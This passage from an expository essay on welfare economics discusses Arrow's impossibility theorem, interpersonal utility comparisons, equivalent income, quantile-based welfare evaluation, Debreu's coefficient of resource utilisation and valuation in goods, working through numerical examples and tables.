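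Either way, one person has won against everyone else on one pair of options. Suppose Ana prefers the park to the pool, everyone else prefers the pool, and society ranks the park higher. By independence, she wins on that pair however anyone ranks the library. Now suppose she ranks the park first, the pool second and the library third, while Ben and Carl both put the pool first. Society prefers the park to the pool, because Ana does, and the pool to the library, because everyone does. It must therefore prefer the park to the library. We haven't said how Ben and Carl rank those two, so Ana's preference alone decides how society ranks them. Repeating this step extends her power to every pair of options, which makes her a dictator. The same reasoning lets us shrink any decisive group until one person is left.

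Weakening the second condition helps little. Suppose society's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, so x can tie with y and y with z while x beats z. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that power then goes to a group whose members each have a veto. If the group includes everyone, almost all disagreements again end in a tie.

Many critics think independence is the condition to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) says that people have offered little justification for it, and describes Gerry Mackie's example of the 2000 American presidential election. Independence requires that society's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader. But Nader was on the ballot, so he was hardly irrelevant in the ordinary sense.

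### Is it cardinality or comparison that matters?

Arrow's impossibility result applies to methods that use only people's rankings, which don't show how strong their preferences are. In 1970, Sen let the method also use a utility number for each person and option. He found that this cardinal information doesn't remove the impossibility unless we can also compare utility between people.

Arrow's proof still applies to utilities measured on a scale with no fixed zero or unit, because independence lets us use only people's utilities for the two options being ranked. Suppose Ana's utility is 10 for the library and 3 for the pool. We can subtract 3 and divide by 7 to get 1 and 0. We can turn any two numbers into 1 and 0 this way if the first is larger, so we learn from them only that she prefers the library. To say that her preference is strong, we would have to compare the gap with another gap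 in her utility, which requires a third option. Independence rules that out, so each person's two numbers carry no more information than a ranking.

| What we know about people's utility | A rule that meets all five conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Each person's ranking | None |
| Each person's cardinal utility | None |
| Rankings, and who is worse off than whom | Maximin |
| Cardinal utility, with gains comparable between people | The sum of utilities |
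| Rankings, and whether each person is above or below a poverty line | The fewest people below the line |

The rule in the last row needs even less than maximin, but it is crude. When two options leave the same number of people below the line, it follows the preference of one person chosen in advance.

This is good evidence that comparisons between people, rather than cardinality, make it possible to escape Arrow's theorem. Grading supports the same conclusion. Suppose voters call each option "good", "acceptable" or "poor", and we rank the options by their middle grade. With an odd number of voters, this method meets Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades, although the grades carry no cardinal information. It works only if "good" means much the same to everyone. If one voter's "good" may be another's "acceptable", the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem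 much like Arrow's applies.

WTP also comes from people's rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to any method that adds it up. Such a method breaks independence. To find out what Ana would pay to have a library instead of a pool, we have to know how she ranks the pool against a third option, a library combined with less money. Adding up compensating variations can also fail to give a consistent ranking, as Boadway's example showed. Fixed reference prices remove the inconsistency, but the method still breaks independence and still counts a unit of money equally for everyone. Breaking independence may be acceptable, and methods that add a standard of fairness to people's rankings do it too. But adding up WTP still requires a judgement beyond people's preferences.

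A rough comparison of people's gains and losses can be enough. Sen gives the example of the emperor Nero, who is supposed to have enjoyed the burning of Rome. We can be sure that he gained less than all the other Romans together lost, without being able to compare any two Romans precisely. Suppose we know only that a unit of Ben's utility is worth between half and twice as much as a unit of Ana's. A policy that gives Ana 3 units and takes 1 from Ben raises the total, because his loss counts as at most 2 of her units. If it takes 2 from him, his loss counts as anything from 1 to 4 of her units, and we can't tell whether the total rises.

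### One fixed set of preferences

Before Arrow, Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 had developed a different kind of social welfare function. Theirs ranks social states for the preferences people actually have, using whatever ethical beliefs an observer supplies. Arrow's method has to produce a ranking for every set of preferences people might have, and his independence condition links the rankings for different sets.

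Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes changed we would have "a new world and a new order", with no reason for the new order to resemble the old one. Samuelson agreed that Arrow's theorem did not affect his function. Sen and others later argued that the two sides disagreed about whether the rankings for different sets of preferences must be linked, not about how many sets to consider. A Bergson-Samuelson function could cover every set if no such link were required.

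In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of Arrow's impossibility theorem for a single set of individual preferences. They replaced independence with neutrality. Neutrality requires society to rank x and y in the same way as z and w if the people who prefer x to y are the same ones who prefer z to w, and the people who prefer y to x are the same ones who prefer w to z.

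The result is easy to see with two people. Suppose Ana and Ben share some chocolates, and each wants as many as possible. If society sides with Ana in one disagreement, neutrality requires it to side with her in all of them, so she is a dictator. Society also can't call every disagreement a tie, as the following three states show.

| | Ana's chocolates | Ben's chocolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | 40 | 50 |
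| q | 30 | 40 |
| r | 60 | 10 |

If disagreement counted as a tie, r would tie with both p and q, because Ana and Ben disagree about r and p and about r and q. Then p and q would have to tie with each other, although both people prefer p to q.

Samuelson replied in 1977 that neutrality is absurd. Suppose Ana has 10 chocolates and Ben has 90, and we approve of moving 10 from Ben to Ana. If Ana had 80 and Ben 20, she would still want 10 more and he would still object, so neutrality requires us to approve of that transfer too. Discussing a similar case, Samuelson wrote that one need not be a strict egalitarian to be "speechless at this requirement".

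The reply succeeds against neutrality, under which we can't consider how much each person has. It also shows how the Bergson-Samuelson function avoids the impossibility. An observer who favours the first transfer but not the second is comparing Ana's situation with Ben's, even if the comparison is about chocolates rather than feelings. We can use the function to state such a judgement precisely, but we can't derive the judgement from people's preferences.

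Aanund Hylland added that a "dictator" is less alarming when we consider only one set of preferences, because someone whose ranking matches society's on every issue may simply have been on the winning side each time.

### Ranking the strength of preferences

People can also rank the differences between options, as Ana did with her holidays. This tells us more than a ranking of the options alone but, when there are few options, less than cardinal utility would. Robbins had said that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein, but by far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. Rothbard replies, in the part of his essay that the Mises Institute published as *Utility Theory*, that choices reveal such a difference only through money. Someone who would pay $10,000 for the Rembrandt, $8,000 for the Holbein and $20 for the Munnings has ranked paintings and sums of money on a single list, which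 doesn't require cardinal utility.

Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, proposes asking people questions such as whether they prefer a to b more than they prefer c to d. He applies the answers to problems in which each person must receive one item. To show how his method differs from adding up money, he uses an example with prices, in which three football fans value tickets for three matches as follows.

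| | Match 1 | Match 2 | Match 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fan 1 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $800 |
| Fan 2 | $100 | $40 | $20 |
| Fan 3 | $20 | $30 | $50 |

Fan 3 should get match 3, which the others like least. Fans 1 and 2 both want match 1, and giving it to either of them is Pareto efficient. Maximising total willingness to pay gives it to fan 1, who would pay $500 more for match 1 than for match 2, while fan 2 would pay only $60 more. Gerasimou instead ranks the move from match 2 to match 1 among each fan's three possible improvements. It is the smallest for fan 1, who values going from match 3 to match 2 at $700, and the second largest for fan 2. He therefore gives match 1 to fan 2, so a fan's wealth no longer decides who gets it.

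As Gerasimou acknowledges, this still requires a comparison between people, because we have to assume that an improvement higher on one person's list matters more than the same improvement lower on another's. But fan 2 may care little about football and still have a largest and a smallest improvement. The result also depends on the match that neither fan gets. If match 3 were worth $1,400 to fan 1, going from match 2 to match 1 would be the second largest improvement for both fans, and the method would no longer favor either fan.

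Gerasimou proves that with three people and three items there is always an allocation that no other beats on this test. With more people the comparisons can form a cycle, though this was very rare in his simulations. People may also gain by misreporting the strength of their preferences, even under a procedure that gives them no reason to lie about their rankings.

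## How can people be compared using only ordinal preferences?

Some economists accept that we cannot tell from people's preferences who is better off, so they use an outside standard to compare them. They choose a reference situation, such as full health, and decide on ethical grounds that people in that situation can be compared by their incomes. They then use each person's own ranking to find the income in the reference situation that would be as good as that person's actual life.

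### Equivalent income

Ana has an income of 30,000 and a bad back, and she would give up 10,000 a year to be in full health. Her life is therefore as good to her as having 20,000 and full health, and 20,000 is her equivalent income. Ben is healthy and has 24,000, so his equivalent income is 24,000. He earns less than Ana but counts as better off. In general,

equivalent income = income − WTP to reach the reference situation

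Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, traces equivalent income to money-metric utility, which uses only a set of prices as the reference situation. Like CV and EV, equivalent income depends only on a person's own ranking.

Suppose Carl is also ill, has 12,000 and would give up 5,000 for full health, so his equivalent income is 7,000. A clinic can cure either Ana or Carl. If we add up WTP, we cure Ana, because 10,000 is more than 5,000. Adding up equivalent incomes gives the same answer, since the cure would raise hers by 10,000 and his by 5,000. But we can also compare the levels of their equivalent incomes, and Carl's is much lower. If we give priority to the worse off by adding up the logarithms of equivalent incomes, his gain counts as 0.54 and hers as 0.41, so we cure Carl.

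Weights based on equivalent income make Ana's dollar count for more than Ben's, whereas weights based on income would do the opposite because he earns less. Fleurbaey, Luchini and colleagues (2013) proposed using equivalent income to set distributional weights for evaluating health care, and tried out the method in a pilot survey.

The method takes WTP from surveys or behaviour, so it has the problems of both. An error in Ana's stated WTP now affects our estimate of how badly off she is, as well as how much she would gain.

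Amartya Sen objected that equivalent income leaves out how people feel. Two people with the same preferences, income and health have the same equivalent income, even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable. Fleurbaey replies that we can include mood in a person's situation, alongside health. He also argues that comparing people's reported satisfaction can respect their judgements less than comparing their equivalent incomes. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that her life is better than his. She used to be richer and is disappointed, so she rates her life 6 out of 10, while his life is improving and he rates it 7. The ratings imply that Ben is better off, which both of them deny. I find this a good argument against relying on satisfaction scores alone, but the claim that people with the same equivalent income are equally well off remains an ethical assumption.

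### Does the reference point decide the answer?

Suppose Eve would always give up half her income to be in full health rather than poor health, and Adam would give up a fifth of his. Each earns 20,000. The table shows their equivalent incomes under two reference situations.

| | Reference: full health | Reference: poor health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eve, healthy | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Adam, healthy | 20,000 | 25,000 |
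| Eve, ill | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Adam, ill | 16,000 | 20,000 |

If poor health is the reference, a healthy Eve counts as far better off than a healthy Adam, only because she would mind illness more. If full health is the reference, they count as equal when healthy, and Eve counts as worse off when both are ill. Fleurbaey suggests choosing a reference situation in which we would be content to compare people by income alone. Full health meets this condition, since hardly anyone thinks two healthy people with the same income are unequal because one values health more.

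The charge of arbitrariness is weak for the health reference but considerably stronger for the others, which are harder to choose. Fleurbaey recommends reference prices close to actual ones, but allows exceptions. If vegetables are an expensive source of protein, for instance, we might choose prices that do not penalise vegetarians. For work, he favours a low reference wage. With a high one, people who don't mind working would count as badly off, because they would gain so much from it. For social status and public goods, he suggests only something in the middle of the range.

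Equivalent income can also rank someone below a person who has less of everything. Suppose Eve earns 25,000, has a mild illness and would give up 10,000 for full health. Adam earns 24,000, has a severe illness and would give up 6,000. Eve is richer and healthier, but her equivalent income is 15,000 and his is 18,000.

Fleurbaey shows that any method that respects people's preferences will have this seemingly serious defect of sometimes ranking a richer and at least equally healthy person as worse off. Suppose we always count the richer person as better off if she is at least as healthy, which puts Eve ahead of Adam. Eve considers her life as good as having 15,000 in full health, and Adam considers his as good as having 18,000 in full health. If we respect these preferences, we can compare the two full-health lives instead, and the same rule then puts Adam ahead. We can avoid the contradiction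 by applying the rule only to people in the reference situation, which here is full health. Under mild conditions, every method that does this while respecting preferences works like equivalent income.

Another option is to leave such pairs unranked. Decancq and Nys (2018), in *Non-parametric well-being comparisons*, count one person as better off than another only if the second would rather have any life the first ranks at least as high as her own than keep his. This method doesn't require a reference point, but it cannot rank Eve and Adam. They applied it to income and health in a survey of 2,260 people.

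### Fair shares and transfers

In 1978 Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed a similar idea in the theory of fair division. They called a division egalitarian equivalent, and therefore fair, if there is one bundle of goods that everyone considers exactly as good as their own share. Suppose there are 12 units of good A and 12 of good B. As before, Adam's utility is 2 for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and Eve's is the other way round. If Adam gets all the A and Eve all the B, each has a utility of 24. Having all the goods would give either of them 36, so each considers their share as good as two thirds of everything, and the division is fair. If Eve then gives Adam 4 units of B, he considers his share as good as 78% of everything, and she considers hers as good as 44%. We can therefore say, without comparing their satisfaction, that she is worse off than he is.

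Most people would accept that if two people have the same tastes and one has more of every good, moving some goods from the richer to the poorer is an improvement. Blackorby and Donaldson's example of rooms and furniture showed that a sum of money-metric utilities can fall after such a transfer. Fleurbaey reports a more general theorem about social rankings that depend only on how people rank their own bundles against other bundles, and that always follow unanimous preferences. Such a ranking can count every transfer of this kind as an improvement only if it gives absolute priority to the worse off of the two people, so that any gain to that person, however small, outweighs any loss to the other.

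Fleurbaey gives an example in which giving less extreme priority to the worse off favors a transfer from a poorer person to a richer one. Two people in fair health have incomes of 100 and 200 and equivalent incomes of 80 and 150. If we take 10 from the poorer person and give it to the richer, their equivalent incomes become 75 and 190. The total rises from 230 to 265, and the sum of logarithms rises too. To reject the transfer, we would need an e above about 2.7 in the formula for income weights, while the British guidance used 1.3 and the American 1.4.

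Fleurbaey defends this result by arguing that anyone who thinks 75 and 190 better than 80 and 150 for two healthy people should think so here too. That is consistent, but the example is odd because the richer person would pay 50 for good health at an income of 200 and only 20 at an income of 210. People usually pay more for health as they get richer. He expects such cases to be mild in practice.

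### The case for adding up money metrics

Blackorby and Donaldson concluded from the transfer problem that money metrics are flawed. Fleurbaey and François Maniquet concluded that we should keep money metrics and give absolute priority to the worst off. In *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?* (2018), Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe reject the premise both sides share, that every transfer from richer to poorer is an improvement.

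Their reason is that a transfer can waste resources. In the example of the rooms, Ana has three rooms, Ben has one, and each has nine pieces of furniture. Ana needs nine pieces and Ben needs one, so 8 of the 18 are idle. If Ana gives Ben a room, they become more equal, but each needs four pieces, so 10 are idle. At a price of 1 per piece, the two additional idle pieces are worth exactly the fall in total money-metric utility, from 14 to 12.

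Bosmans and colleagues therefore require society to approve only transfers that leave the total amount of each good unchanged and also leave unchanged which totals would be enough to keep everyone as well off. They add four conditions:

- Swapping the bundles of two people with the same tastes makes no difference.
- Small changes in what people have never cause a jump in the ranking.
- Giving someone more of everything is an improvement.
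- Society compares people by matching each person's bundle to one of a set of nested reference sets, as equivalent income and egalitarian equivalence do.

They prove that a ranking meets all five conditions only if it depends on people's money-metric utilities at some fixed reference prices, and ranks a more equal distribution of those utilities at least as high as a less equal one with the same total.

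The theorem lets us combine the money metrics by a plain sum, a sum of logarithms or a rule very close to maximin. In the example of the rooms, the plain sum favours the unequal division, while the sum of logarithms favours the equal one, because 6 × 6 is more than 12 × 2. So the theorem doesn't conflict with Samuelson's warning against treating the total as an ethical goal. It does rule out measuring well-being as a fraction of a fixed bundle, as Pazner and Schmeidler did, unless we drop the condition about jumps and give absolute priority to the worst off.

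I think this is a good answer to Blackorby and Donaldson if the idle goods could be useful elsewhere. If nobody could ever sell or use the spare furniture, it is hard to see why it should count as a cost of giving Ben a second room. The theorem also doesn't determine which reference prices to use. Bosmans and colleagues suggest taking a range of prices and relying only on rankings that hold for all of them.

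All these methods avoid Arrow's theorem by violating his independence condition, since they use people's rankings of their lives against a reference situation that may not be one of the available options.

### Judging a policy by the median

Another approach is to compare policies by the well-being of the person in the middle. If one policy would leave five people with well-being of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and another would leave everyone with 5, the person in the middle would have 3 under the first and 5 under the second.

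| | 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 22 | 5 |
| Mean of logarithms | 1.56 | 1.61 |
| Median | 3 | 5 |

The unequal policy has the higher mean, but the equal policy does if we take logarithms first, so comparing means gives a stable ranking only if well-being is cardinal. The equal policy has the higher median on both scales, and on any other scale that changes everyone's numbers in the same way and keeps their order, because rescaling doesn't change who is in the middle.

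Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, propose judging policies by the median or another quantile of welfare, such as the level that a quarter of people fall below. A planner who dislikes inequality more would choose a lower quantile, and choosing the lowest gives the maximin rule.

The median still requires us to compare levels between people. Multiplying the third and fourth people's numbers by ten changes neither person's ranking of the two policies. But the first policy then gives 1, 2, 30, 40 and 100, with a median of 30, and the second gives 5, 5, 50, 50 and 5, with a median of 5, so the median now favors the first policy instead of the second.

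In health, Manski and Mullahy get levels that can be compared between people by assuming that a given number of years in full health, followed by death, is equally good for everyone. If Ana ranks ten years with severe pain equal to six healthy years, and Ben ranks them equal to eight, the value is 6 for Ana and 8 for Ben. This is the same method as equivalent income, with healthy years in place of money.

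One study applies quantiles to a survey in which 1,200 people in the United Kingdom valued health states on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. In one state, people have severe pain and severe anxiety or depression but few other problems. In another, they can't walk or look after themselves, and their other problems are moderate.

| | Severe pain and anxiety | Unable to walk or look after oneself |
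| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Lower quartile | 0.10 to 0.20 | Below 0 |
| Median | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Upper quartile | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

The pain is worse by the median. The disability is slightly worse by the mean and much worse by the lower quartile, because at least a quarter of respondents considered it worse than death. Fewer than 90 people valued each state, so the difference in means could easily be chance. The quartiles are more useful, because they show that a health service would have to decide whose view of disability should count.

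The main objection to comparing policies by a quantile, such as the median, is that this ignores everyone except the person at that quantile. If five people each have 5 and a policy leaves them with 0, 0, 6, 6 and 6, the median rises although two people lose everything. Kevin Roberts called such rules "positional dictatorship" in 1980, because whoever occupies the chosen position decides the outcome. Manski and Mullahy suggest breaking ties with a second quantile, and then a third, but this helps only when the first quantile is the same under both policies.

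The median can rise even when most people lose. Suppose five people have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A policy raises the first to 60 and takes 1 from each of the others, leaving 60, 19, 29, 39 and 49. Four of the five are worse off, but the median has risen from 30 to 39. An official who uses the median should therefore also report how many people lose and by how much.

### Measuring waste without money

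We can measure how much an economy wastes without comparing people. In 1951 Gérard Debreu proposed the coefficient of resource utilisation, the smallest share of an economy's total resources that could keep everyone as well off as they are now.

Suppose Ana and Ben both rank baskets by multiplying loaves of bread by pieces of cheese. Ana has 8 loaves and 2 pieces, and Ben has 2 loaves and 8 pieces, so each has a utility of 16. Each would be just as well off with 4 loaves and 4 pieces. That would take 8 of the 10 loaves and 8 of the 10 pieces, so the coefficient is 0.8, and a fifth of each good is wasted. The coefficient depends on people's rankings and the total resources, and relabelling anyone's utility doesn't change it.

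The amount of waste depends on which goods we imagine saving. Debreu's measure is based on saving the same share of every good, here 2 loaves and 2 pieces of cheese. Maurice Allais had earlier proposed measuring the saving in one good. If we keep all the cheese, 3.6 loaves are surplus. Both measures still show waste in the same cases.

*When Do Markets Work?* (Li, Zenou and Zhou, 2026) connects Debreu's coefficient to a cardinal measure of welfare. Suppose utility is ½ ln(loaves) + ½ ln(pieces), so that Ana and Ben each have ln 4, or 1.39. If each person's utility has a weight of 0.5, the best division gives each of them 5 loaves and 5 pieces. The weighted total is then ln 5, or 1.61, so the welfare loss is 0.22. If Ana's weight is 0.75 and Ben's is 0.25, the best division gives her more, and the loss is 0.35. The smallest loss for any weights is 0.22, which equals −ln(0.8), where 0.8 is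 Debreu's coefficient.

Li and colleagues prove this for logarithmic utilities in markets where one person's consumption affects others. In an example with three consumers, the coefficient is 0.975, so 2.5% of all resources could disappear without making anyone worse off than in the market outcome.

The result shows that a particular cardinal loss, with the weights most favourable to the present division, contains no more information than an ordinal measure of waste. It doesn't show that the logarithmic scale measures satisfaction. If we use the square root of loaves × pieces instead, the smallest loss is 1, while the coefficient is still 0.8.

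The coefficient doesn't show whether a policy is good. If Ana had everything, the coefficient would be 1, because no resources could be saved without making her worse off. It would also be 1 if a fire destroyed 3 loaves and 3 pieces and Ana and Ben shared the rest equally, although both would have 3.5 of each good and be worse off than before.

### Valuing things in goods

Many problems with WTP involve prices, so we might hope to solve them by measuring value in goods. *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making* (Lozada, 2024) develops this idea by asking, for instance, how many apples a person would give up for an extra banana. Because this measure uses no prices, Boadway's false gains from price changes can't arise.

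Other inconsistencies remain. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank baskets by the number of apples times the number of bananas. Each has 10 apples, but Ana has 6 bananas and Ben has 4. The government moves 2 bananas from Ana to Ben, and we measure each person's gain or loss in apples.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CV of the move | −5 | +3.3 | −1.7 |
| EV of the move | −3.3 | +5 | +1.7 |
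| CV of moving them back | +3.3 | −5 | −1.7 |
| EV of moving them back | +5 | −3.3 | +1.7 |

An official who adds up EVs would move the bananas and then move them back, while one who adds up CVs would do neither. Lozada also finds cases where the sum of CVs is positive in both directions. This requires at least one person to value an extra banana less, in apples, when they are better off, which is uncommon. The contradiction in the table arises because each person asks for more to give up bananas than they would pay to get them, which is not unusual.

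Valuation in goods can also require more of a good than the other person has. If the government took 5 of Ana's 6 bananas, she would need 50 more apples to be as well off as before, but Ben has only 10.

Lozada gives an example in which applying Kaldor's test twice, with gains measured in goods, transfers everything one person owns to the other. Applying Hicks's test twice from the same starting point transfers almost everything the other way. Lozada considers measuring value in goods a poor guide to policy.
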